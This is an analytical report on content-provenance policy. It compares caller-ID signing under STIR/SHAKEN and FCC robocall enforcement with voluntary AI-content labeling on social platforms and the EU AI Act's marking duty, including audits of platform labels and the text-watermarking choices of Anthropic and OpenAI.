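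The largest carriers, such as Verizon, AT&T and Comcast, have signed most of the calls they send one another since at least 2023. The system barely works among other carriers. TNS found that the signed share of calls between carriers outside the top group fell by nearly a quarter in 2024, a year after the last fixed extension ran out.

The rise from 38.4 to 54.8 percent in the TransNexus sample is the most encouraging result in the table, and the company called the new figure its highest ever. The rise followed the rule change on certificates and a mass removal of carriers in August 2025. But the sample also changed, from what TransNexus described as well over a hundred carriers in 2025 to hundreds in 2026, so some of the increase may come from new customers with better-connected networks.

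Of every 10,000 calls in August 2026, about 3,380 arrived with an A-level attestation, and 54 of those (1.6 percent) were robocalls. Another 570 arrived with a B, including 22 robocalls, and 800 with a C, including 62. A call with an A was thus about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as a call with a C, which is what the designers would hope for. But A-level calls were so common that they still made up 39 percent of the robocalls that carried an attestation level.

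TransNexus gives 3.2 percent as the robocall share "among all calls". If that includes unsigned calls, 320 of the 10,000 calls were robocalls, and about 43 percent of those arrived with an attestation level, compared with 47.5 percent of all calls. In that case, the presence of a signature alone gave the last carrier almost no indication of whether a call was a robocall, and the carrier had to rely on the level and the signer's name.

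The signer's name may be more useful than the attestation rating. TransNexus tracks the ten authorized signers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls. These companies gave an A rating to 93.4 percent of the calls they signed in August 2025 and to 71 percent a year later. A carrier that trusted every A equally would have trusted most of the calls these companies signed.

Robocall volume has hardly changed since the STIR/SHAKEN mandate. If YouMail's 2020 figure runs through the end of November, Americans were getting about 3.8 billion robocalls a month before the mandate, roughly what they got in October 2025. Complaints fell by 38 percent from 2019 to 2022, but half of that drop came in 2020, before providers had to sign calls. The totals include calls that people want, such as appointment reminders, and scam and telemarketing calls made up only about 2.1 billion of the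 October 2025 total. STIR/SHAKEN was also meant specifically to stop spoofing, which doesn't include calls from scammers who rent real numbers.

### Off the list, off the network

The FCC's strongest tool against robocalls is the Robocall Mitigation Database, which involves no cryptography. It is a public list, opened in April 2021, in which carriers certify whether they sign calls and describe what they do about illegal ones. At first only the carriers at the two ends of a call had to file, and only those with an extension had to describe their plans. Now every carrier in the chain must do both. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) explains that a carrier may accept calls directly from another carrier only if that carrier is on the list. This makes the FCC a gatekeeper, since when it removes a company, the carriers directly connected to that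 company must stop taking its calls.

The FCC's power to remove a carrier is in principle as severe as the EPA's power to shut down a carmaker in 1973. The FCC can use it against a small carrier because the removal does little damage beyond that carrier's own customers, but it would be much harder to use against AT&T.

For the list's first four years, removal from it was mostly a threat. On August 6, 2025, the Enforcement Bureau removed 185 carriers. The FCC (2025) said they had kept deficient filings after repeated warnings and had apparently either taken part in illegal robocall campaigns or failed to help investigators. On August 25 the Bureau removed more than 1,200 others for failing to keep their filings accurate (FCC, 2025). Other carriers had two business days to stop taking their calls. TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025) puts the two rounds together at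 about 13.7 percent of the filings on record.

*FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) puts the agency's total at more than 1,400 removals since January 2025, so nearly all of them happened in that one month. Most were over paperwork. That makes sense as enforcement, because a missing or outdated form is easy to prove, but it makes the total a poor measure of how many robocallers lost their connection.

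Cases about the calls themselves take longer. According to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026), the FCC warned a company called Belthrough about suspected illegal traffic in September 2025, issued an initial finding in February 2026 and removed the company in March. After the first warning, Belthrough kept transmitting suspect calls, some of which impersonated banks and internet providers. In November 2026 the FCC used a quicker route against eight carriers that had ignored requests to trace calls. Carriers have 24 hours to answer such requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026), so a failure to answer is about as easy to prove as a faulty form.

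The list has also filled up again. If the August 2025 rounds took out 13.7 percent, they left about 8,700 filings. In April 2026 there were 10,872, and by July more than 11,000. Some of the growth is surely legitimate, since the FCC reminded mobile resellers in February that they must file too. But the July proposal includes a long section on keeping removed companies from coming back, which suggests that a company can get back in by filing a new form under a new name.

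A carrier removed from the list may still have the right to sign calls. Carriers generally have to be on the list to get a signing credential, but the Governance Authority has its own process for revoking one.

The system relies on carriers to police the companies that pay them. ZipDX, a conferencing company that studies illegal calls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls it had analyzed, so a small group of carriers could do a lot of good. The National Consumer Law Center described how carriers kept accepting scam calls from a company called SK Teleco after repeated traces had pointed to it. The rule at the time told carriers to take "reasonable and effective steps" against high volumes of illegal traffic, which left each carrier more room to decide that it had done enough than a rule based on whether a name is on a list.

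In May 2026 the FCC proposed to spell out those steps. Before taking a carrier's traffic, a company would have to find out who owns the carrier, check that its address is a real place of business, and look into past investigations of its owners. Commissioner Olivia Trusty supported the effort after roughly five years of uneven compliance (Trusty 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*). In November the FCC also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from getting US phone numbers directly (Mack 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). That decision was at least as much about espionage as about robocalls.

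### A valid signature on a cloned voice

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters there got a call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party official who was running a write-in campaign for Biden, according to CyberScoop. The recording cost $150 to make, according to a commissioner's statement that the FCC (2024) released.

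Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was responsible for the calls and hired Voice Broadcasting Corp. to make them. Voice Broadcasting used Life Corp.'s equipment, and Life Corp. used Lingo Telecom to put the calls on the public network. Lingo signed them with an A-level attestation. The FCC (2024) counted 2,000 calls when it proposed a fine, while In Compliance (2024) reported nearly 4,000 after the case ended.

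Life was a longtime customer of Lingo, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes, so Lingo knew who had handed it the calls. But it had not checked whether anyone in the chain had the right to use Sullivan's number, so the calls should have received a B at best. The signature was valid, and a carrier that checked it would have found nothing wrong, but the statement Lingo had signed was false. Unsigned calls might have met more suspicion. The FCC argued that the A did harm of its own, because it made other carriers less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious.

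In May 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo, the first of its kind. Lingo settled in August for $1 million, or $500 a call by the FCC's count. It also had to hire a senior manager who knew the signing rules and accept stricter limits than other carriers. Telecompetitor's *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M* reports that Lingo may now give a call an A only if it supplied the calling number itself. This limit would have kept the A off the Biden calls, but it will also deny an A to an honest business that got its numbers from another carrier, making its calls slightly more likely to be blocked.

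Nothing in the settlement would detect a fake voice, though. If Kramer had rented a number from Lingo and called from it, the A-level attestation would have been accurate and the recording just as deceptive. TNS describes a version of this problem with SIM boxes, devices that route calls through many ordinary mobile SIM cards, so that a scam call comes from a real subscriber's number.

Signed metadata such as C2PA has the same limit, because the signature proves who made a statement about a file but not that the statement is true. An AI company that signs "our model made this" has one advantage over Lingo, since it knows this firsthand. A tool that signs a file as an original photograph relies on the customer's word, as Lingo did, if the customer's claim is its only basis for signing.

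The FCC's May 2026 proposal would write the three levels into its rules and restrict when a carrier may use them. It would also require the company that directly serves the caller to choose the level, which TransNexus' *FCC Know-Your-Upstream-Provider and SHAKEN rules adopted* describes as a big step toward accountability. In New Hampshire, this would probably have moved the decision from Lingo to a company closer to Kramer. That company would have known more about him and would also have been the one he was paying.

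## Voluntary AI labels on social platforms

Carriers sign calls because the FCC orders them to, but AI companies and social platforms began marking and labeling AI images and video under public promises, with no legal deadline. These voluntary efforts are the baseline for judging the labeling laws, because a law's effect includes only results that companies would not have delivered anyway.

### Promises with room in them

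In July 2023 several leading AI companies made the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to develop "robust mechanisms", such as watermarks or provenance data, to show when audio or visual content, but not text, came from AI. The commitment covered only systems that were more powerful than those already on the market (for images, DALL-E 2) and were introduced after the company had developed its watermark. The document sets no date for developing one, so a company could release several unmarked image generators in the meantime without breaking its commitment. The companies also promised tools for checking whether a file came from their systems. Three years later Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found such tools for six of thirteen companies.

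An election pledge followed in February 2024. In *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), signatories committed to "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic AI audio, images and video. Platforms also committed to "seeking to detect" deceptive election content. These commitments ran only through 2024. Twenty companies signed at first, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Munich Security Conference, where they announced the accord, later counted 27 signatories.

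Several of the same companies joined C2PA, the group behind Content Credentials. By September 2024 its members included Google, Amazon, Meta and TikTok (Adobe, 2024). Membership doesn't require a company to mark its own output or to show anyone else's marks.

The platforms' own statements were more specific. Meta said in early 2024 that it was building tools to read the AI information in C2PA metadata and in that of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. It planned to use them to label images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock. In May 2024, TikTok announced in *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024) that it had begun to label images and videos that arrived with Content Credentials. It said that within months it would also attach its own credentials, which would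 stay on a video after download. LinkedIn started showing a small C2PA tag and warned that it could not yet identify all AI content, according to MediaPost's *LinkedIn Begins Labeling AI-Generated Content*. Google promised the least. Richardson (2024) said in *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* that Google would use the credentials in search and advertising, but was only "exploring" a notice on YouTube, which would be for camera footage.

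### 516 posts and one video

Indicator tested these promises by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks, and reported the results in October 2025. The platforms labeled 169 of the posts, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. TikTok labeled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, 17 months after it said it had started reading other companies' marks. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators, which is hard to excuse because each company controlled both the generator and the platform. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and called labeling a work in progress.

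In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test by making more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posting them on the same five platforms. The table combines Indicator's scores with IPTC's account of what each platform recognized.

| Platform | Share labeled | Recognized | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67 percent | Everything from OpenAI and Google | Meta AI |
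| Pinterest | 67 percent | OpenAI and Meta AI | Google |
| YouTube | About 50 percent | Everything from OpenAI | Meta AI |
| TikTok | About a third | Some files from OpenAI or Google | Meta AI |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Some Meta AI images | Apparently anything marked only with C2PA |

LinkedIn and Pinterest tied at two-thirds because each could read the marks of two of the three generators. If the test had included a fourth generator that added no marks, both would probably have scored about 50 percent. The percentages therefore measure how platforms handled files from these three companies, not how much of the AI content in an ordinary feed is labeled.

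Every platform except Instagram labeled a larger share of test posts in March than in October. If each received about the same number of posts, the five averaged about 46 percent, up from 33. The comparison is rough because the October test included at least one tool, TikTok's own, that the March test did not. TikTok's gain is clearer. In October it labeled no videos made with outside tools, and in March it labeled about a third of a set made entirely with them.

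Both audits started from files whose origin the tester knew. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), AI Forensics, a nonprofit that studies platforms' algorithms, instead looked for AI images in search results and checked whether they had labels. On TikTok, 58 percent had no label in the first round and 41 percent had none in the second. On Instagram, only 23 percent had a label, but that was three of 13 posts. The researchers could not count AI images they failed to recognize, so the true unlabeled share may be higher.

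The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports a test in which reporters made one video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, checked that it carried Content Credentials with the words "Created using Generative AI", and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything to viewers, in a description they had to click to open, and its notice ("Altered or synthetic content") didn't mention AI. One video is too few to estimate how often platforms label AI content, but its treatment on all eight is good evidence that they routinely remove credentials.

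### Where the mark gets lost

A viewer sees a label only if the generator marks the file, the mark is still there when the file reaches the platform, the platform checks for that kind of mark, and it then puts a notice where people will see it. As with signed phone calls, losses at each step compound, but here they follow a more regular pattern, which makes them easier to diagnose and fix. Whether a call keeps its signature depends on the route it takes, whereas LinkedIn labeled all of OpenAI's files and none of Meta's.

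Some AI-generated files never get a mark. The Washington Post reported that in October 2025 the developer version of Sora added neither Content Credentials nor the visible logo. The big commercial tools have since improved. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) found C2PA data in all its test files, which were made with CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe Firefly, ChatGPT, Runway and OpenAI's developer site for Sora. But anyone who wants to deceive can still choose a tool that adds no mark.

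Other files carry a mark that the platform doesn't read. IPTC has a standard vocabulary for stating where an image came from, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all use it. Meta AI writes the statement in a field of the ordinary photo metadata. OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA manifest, a signed record that travels with the file, though they use different versions of the C2PA standard. In March 2026 LinkedIn read only the manifest. Instagram apparently read only the ordinary field, although Meta had promised two years earlier to read both formats. Pinterest checked both places but couldn't interpret Google's more complex manifest. So an image that Meta AI had marked correctly appeared without a label on LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube. IPTC recommends that generators write the statement in both places. It has an interest in its own format, but the advice is sound and would cost an AI company very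 little.

Meta's automatic labels also cover only still images. Video and audio get a label if the poster discloses using AI or if Meta's policy staff step in. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a March 2026 decision by the body that reviews Meta's content rulings, describes a case where neither happened in time. In June 2025 a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI video of ruined buildings in Haifa without disclosing that it was AI. It got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Board took the case. Meta then decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter.

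A platform can read a mark and label the file before stripping the mark, but stripping makes it harder for the next platform to label the file. The Haifa video seems to have started on TikTok and spread to Facebook, Instagram and X. A watermark in the pixels would be more likely than metadata to survive that kind of reposting, but in the *Drowning in AI Slop* files from those tools, only Google's, the ChatGPT image and the Runway image contained Google's SynthID watermark. More files will soon contain it. Google said in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026) that it had watermarked over 100 billion images and videos, and that OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs were adopting the system.

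Finally, Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading promoter of C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the mark but sometimes use the data only internally. Labels that do exist are often hard to see. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* reports that Meta's labels often appear only when a user expands the post's description, and that TikTok creators' own disclosures get buried among hashtags.

### Real photographs, "Made with AI"

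Platforms have a reason to be careful about labels. When Meta began labeling images in May 2024, it put "Made with AI" on anything whose metadata mentioned an AI tool. That included real photographs with small edits, and photographers were furious, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info" but kept labeling the same images. Meta says in its own account, Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, that it discovered even minor edits were triggering the label.

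The metadata was accurate, because an AI tool had been used on the file. But viewers mostly want to know whether the scene happened, and they can't tell that from "made with AI." Fortune (2024) also questioned whether "AI-generated" means wholly generated or merely edited. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* gives examples of what creators must disclose, including a fake tornado approaching a real city and AI-generated music. Creators don't need to disclose beauty filters, a clone of their own voice, or an AI backdrop that makes a parked car seem to move. These distinctions are sensible, but software can't make most of them from a metadata field.

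The companies also point to immature technology. A Google spokesperson told the Post that adoption would take time. The Oversight Board, though critical of Meta, acknowledged that not all AI tools attach the metadata and that users can easily strip it. These obstacles are real and explain why no platform could label everything, but they explain much less about the audit failures, most of which involved images and videos made entirely by AI, using tools from three of the largest companies in the field. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow". That timeline may be optimistic, but LinkedIn's perfect score on OpenAI and Google files shows that labeling them was possible.

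### What viewers do with a label

Meta has published the largest set of numbers, in *Labeling AI Content* (2025). Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook displayed the "AI info" label more than 380 billion times, and users clicked or otherwise acted on it about 26 million times, or once in every 15,000 views. The rate was about once in 17,000 on Instagram and once in about 300 on Threads, which is much smaller. Meta called this "notable user engagement". People can read a label without clicking on it, much as parents used television ratings without switching on the V-chip, so low click rates don't prove that people missed it. But "AI info" is vague, and a reader who never clicks doesn't learn whether AI made the picture or retouched it.

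Experiments suggest that people understand plainer labels. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews research in which participants correctly took "AI Generated" to describe how content was made, and read "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" as signs of an intent to mislead.

Understanding a label doesn't always change what people think. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment in which a random sample of UK adults read a text and half were told that AI had written it. Those people rated it less accurate, but the label had few other effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read messages about four policy proposals that were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or not labeled. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it, but the labels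 had no significant effect on how much the messages changed people's views, how accurate people found them or whether they would share them.

That null result is weaker evidence against labels than it seems. An argument can be good whoever wrote it, so there's no obvious reason for a label to make it less persuasive. A label could matter more for a photograph, which counts as evidence only if a camera recorded the scene.

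*That's another doom I haven't thought about* tested AI labels on images by pairing true and false claims with AI and human-made pictures. The labels reduced belief in false claims shown with AI images, as intended. But they also made participants more willing to believe false claims shown with unlabeled, human-made pictures, and more doubtful of true claims shown with labeled AI ones. Participants treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true. Fact-check warnings have a similar side effect, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. When only some posts carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain the policy to them, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

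Partial labeling can make unlabeled fakes more credible. Suppose a feed has 1,000 posts, 100 of them AI-made. Ten of those 100 are deceptive, and their makers chose a tool that adds no mark. If the platform labels two-thirds of the other 90, or 60 posts, the chance that an unlabeled post is AI-made falls from 10 percent to about 4 percent. Viewers then have good reason to trust unlabeled posts more, but the ten deceptive posts are also unlabeled and benefit from that trust. Labeling more of the honest AI content makes this worse unless the platform also catches fakes that carry no mark.

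A warning about harm might work better than a statement of origin. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts, but that origin labels alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Warnings that a post could mislead were better at discouraging sharing. On TikTok, AI Forensics found no significant difference in engagement between labeled and unlabeled AI content. Warning labels, however, require someone to decide that a post is misleading. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply its "High Risk AI" label, which is why the Haifa video never got one.

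### What moved in 2026

YouTube made the most visible change. In May 2026, it announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that labels on photorealistic AI content would move to just below the player, or onto the video itself for Shorts. It also began to label undisclosed AI video that its systems detect. Creators can correct a mistaken label, except when the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or carries C2PA data showing that AI generated all of it. This seems a fair answer to the photographers' complaint, because the labels most likely to be wrong are the easiest to contest.

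TikTok moved up to the C2PA steering committee in July, and C2PA (2026) reported that the company had labeled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. Without knowing how much AI content TikTok carries, we can't tell whether that is 90 percent of it or 30. The count of 55 million CableCARDs in leased boxes was a flawed measure of success for the same reason.

Meta did less than its Oversight Board asked for in seven recommendations, which included attaching Content Credentials to everything Meta AI makes and showing them to users. Meta must respond to the Board publicly within 60 days but can reject its recommendations. *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, by Board co-chair Mansour, describes Meta's reply of May 8. Meta refused to write a separate set of rules for AI content and said its existing crisis procedures already covered another recommendation. It called three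 partly implemented, including the one on credentials. It was still studying the other two, which were to use the high-risk labels more often and to publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI use. A few of the Board's earlier recommendations have been under study for more than two years.

Upcoming laws probably account for some of this progress. By the spring of 2026, companies knew that binding rules in the European Union and California were close, and that California's duty on large platforms would start in 2027. The October 2025 result, one post in three, is therefore the better estimate of what voluntary promises alone had achieved, though companies could already see legislation coming then.

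Voluntary pledges worked better on AI companies than on platforms. A generator can add metadata once, at almost no cost, and most of the big ones now do. A platform that shows the label has to deal with angry creators, while a rival that shows nothing doesn't, and users rarely complain about a label they never saw. The pledges didn't change these incentives, because none of them set a share of content to label or a penalty for missing it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of platform policies, found that only a few platforms go beyond adding a label when a user breaks the disclosure rules. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI law, told Indicator that its results showed such commitments "cannot be taken seriously". His judgment is about right for Instagram but too harsh on the companies that build the generators.

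## The European Union's marking duty

Unlike the voluntary pledges, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets a penalty for leaving AI output unmarked. Its marking duty has covered both old and new AI systems since December 2, 2026. A company that ignores it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The Act sets no measurable threshold for a mark, so companies look to a voluntary code of practice for details. Independent experts finished the code 53 days before the duty began.

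### Providers mark, deployers disclose

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission explains that providers may also consider the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

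A provider with a weak mark can therefore defend itself by arguing that nothing stronger works, that stronger marks cost too much, or that its competitors do no better. An image generator provider that adds no mark has a much harder defense, because the biggest generators already add metadata.

凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes the duty's two exemptions. One covers tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the user's input. The other covers systems that the law authorizes for detecting or preventing crime. The editing exemption is harder to apply. A spell-checker clearly qualifies and a tool that writes a whole essay clearly doesn't, but many people now ask a chatbot to tidy up three paragraphs and get back something in between. *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, a critique from March 2026, named this ambiguity as one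 of two problems that the EU could not solve on its timetable. The other was that the marking technology wasn't ready.

The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 were supposed to help with the first problem by clarifying which companies and systems the article covers, how its exemptions work, and how a company can show that it complies. The Commission published them in July 2026, only days before the duty began.

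Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, the people and organizations that use AI professionally, to disclose deepfakes. The Act defines these as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. News organizations can generally rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for this exception, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

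Both duties leave out two groups that matter a lot for deception: people who post fake videos for personal reasons, who aren't deployers, and social platforms. Article 50 doesn't require a platform to read a provider's mark, keep it in the file or show it to anyone. A platform could strip the mark from a properly marked video, as all eight platforms did in the Washington Post's test, without breaking this article. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge said of the new rules that providers will have to work with platforms to make the marks visible, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

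### Six months, three months, four months

Both duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a six-month grace period, until February 2, 2027, for marking by systems already on the market. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, says the extra time was for building technically robust marking tools into those systems. The European Parliament wanted three months, and the two sides compromised on four.

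The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives providers until December 2, 2026 to make systems that were on the market before August 2 comply with Article 50(2). The stated reason is to let them adapt "without disrupting the market". The law also postponed other parts of the AI Act. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay did not cover the other transparency duties, so deployers had to disclose deepfakes from August.

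Parliament approved the text on June 16 and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on June 29. It appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Companies thus got legal certainty about the delay six days before the original deadline. For more than eight months before that, they knew a delay was likely but not how long it would be or whether it would take effect in time.

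The four-month marking delay was short compared with most of the telecom extensions and with this law's other postponements. The law moved one large group of rules, for AI systems that the Act calls high-risk, from August 2026 to December 2027. But the marking delay covered nearly everything already in use in August, so for four months the duty applied mainly to new products.

The best argument for the delay is that providers had known about the duty since 2024 but didn't know what would satisfy it until the code came out on June 10. Television makers made a similar complaint about the V-chip, and the FCC accepted it. The argument is much stronger for text than for images, because C2PA metadata and image watermarks had been available for years. A grace period for text alone would have given providers time where they needed it.

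In a study published in early 2025, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38 percent marked their output adequately. This is the best baseline for measuring the law's effect on generators, because it dates from well before the deadline. The proportion of images marked adequately may be higher if the biggest companies are among the 38 percent, because they make a large share of the images.

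The grace period also left unclear whether it covered new models added to older products. Under the Omnibus law, a significant design change ends the protection for older high-risk systems, but the clause on marking has no such provision. ChatGPT had been on the market since 2022, so OpenAI could have argued that a model it added in September 2026 was part of an old system. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* takes the stricter view that any Claude model launched from August 2 has to support marking on its first day. The question has mattered much less since December 2.

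### What the code gained and lost

The code has one section for providers and one for deployers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the AI Act, organized the drafting. Independent chairs led two working groups of companies, academics and civil society organizations. Industry participants worried about cost and feasibility, while civil society and academic experts wanted stronger safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission advances AI transparency code under EU AI Act*. The first draft came out in December 2025 and the second in March 2026.

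Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), another law firm's analysis, compares the drafts with the final text.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final code, June 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of marking | Several, without specifics | At least two where one can't meet the law's criteria; one is enough for free-form text and some closed devices |
| Metadata | Less detailed | Digitally signed, time-stamped and tamper-evident |
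| Watermark that anyone can read, for audio, images and video | Mandatory in the second draft | One of several options |
| Fingerprinting and logging | Required "where necessary" in the first draft | Optional |
| Detectors that work across providers | Less demanding | Required by February 2, 2027 |
| Short text | No fixed threshold | No watermark needed under 200 tokens |

The metadata rule could fix one of the failures in Indicator's audits, the missing labels on Meta AI's images. Meta AI used an ordinary metadata field, which isn't digitally signed. Meta has signed the code, so it would have to add a digitally signed record as well. If it uses C2PA for this, LinkedIn should be able to label Meta AI's images the same way as OpenAI's and Google's.

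Dropping the mandatory public watermark is the most debatable change. Every provider has its own detector, and a fact-checker with an image of unknown origin may have to try them one after another. With a public watermark, one program could check images from every provider. But open detection also helps forgers, so the drafters had a reason not to require a public watermark.

Instead, the final code lets a provider choose among four ways to make its watermark detection interoperable:

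1. a standard interface that sends a query to the right detector;
2. a public "signpost" in the content that says which detector to use;
3. a shared detector, run by a group of signatories;
4. anything else that works about as well.

The code's deadline for interoperability is February 2, 2027, the date the Commission first proposed for the end of the whole grace period. Interoperability is also one of the Act's four criteria, for which the Act set a deadline of August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for older systems. Signatories that follow the code in effect get up to six more months to meet that criterion.

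Providers must also offer a detection tool, in principle free of charge. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if the tool is expensive to run. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups always get free access with no limit on volume.

The deployers' section changed too. The first draft required deployers to sort content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted", using common categories. The final code dropped that requirement and focuses on the label's appearance and placement. The EU offers three icons, and tests in several member states found that people noticed and understood the versions with a written word such as "modified" much better. A label must be recognizable at first exposure without a click, and normally sits inside the content. Meta's "AI info" label, which often appears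 only when a user expands the post's description, would not meet that standard, but it doesn't have to when Meta labels someone else's post, because Meta isn't the deployer.

### The 200-token line

A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens are roughly 150 words. According to the Euractiv report that Uuk summarizes, Kalina Bontcheva, a University of Sheffield professor who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking affects quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers. Article 50(2) sets no minimum length. Most social media comments and product reviews are shorter than 150 words, so fake reviews written by a bot will often be below the length at which the code calls for providers to watermark text.

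OpenAI's own figures suggest a good technical reason for the threshold, which is that its text watermark quickly stops being useful below 200 tokens. In the company's tests, the watermark was detectable in about 80 percent of 200-token passages when the detector was set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked text (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). If every token adds the same amount of independent evidence, the detector would catch about 23 percent of 50-token passages, 47 percent of 100-token passages and 98 percent of 400-token passages. These are only rough estimates because real text is messier.

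The detector isn't very useful at 200 tokens either. If a newspaper received 1,000 letters of that length and ChatGPT had written 20 of them, the detector would flag 16 of the 20, along with about 10 of the 980 written by people. More than a third of the flagged letters would be human-written. The detection rate falls to 17 percent if someone changes a quarter of the words. If all 20 senders did that, the detector would catch three or four of their letters and still flag about 10 human-written ones.

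Changing a quarter of the words does so much damage because a watermark usually ties each word to a few words before it. If each word is tied to the two before it, replacing a random quarter of the text leaves only about 42 percent of those three-word groups intact (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). OpenAI's method may differ in its details. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) is a little more optimistic, saying that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely. Both companies can be right, since longer texts leave more of the pattern to find.

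Researchers had trouble comparing the available methods. To test text watermarks against the Act's four criteria, *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) had to create its own classification because the existing ones lacked clarity, precision or completeness. In May 2026, a month before the final code, the European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) was still sorting the options into five families.

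### Two ways to mark a chatbot's text

Anthropic and OpenAI have both started to watermark text because of the EU law, and they have made nearly opposite choices about where.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would use a version of Google's SynthID-Text. It said the watermark would apply worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to one region. The watermark covers the company's own products and Claude models that customers reach through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also said it would add the mark to older models over the coming months, and by December 3 its list of models with text watermarks went back as far as Claude Opus 3. This is decent evidence that the December deadline influenced at least one company. According to the list, output from six older models may not reliably carry the mark if a user changes certain settings that control how the model picks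 words.

OpenAI announced on October 5 that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in the EU within weeks. Businesses that build products with its models through the API can choose to turn the watermark on, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

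A startup that sells a writing assistant under its own name, built on an OpenAI model, counts as the provider of that assistant, so the marking duty falls on the startup. OpenAI's opt-in approach is legally defensible, but it depends on thousands of smaller companies knowing about the rule and turning marking on. Anthropic's approach removes that step because the text is already marked when it reaches the startup's product.

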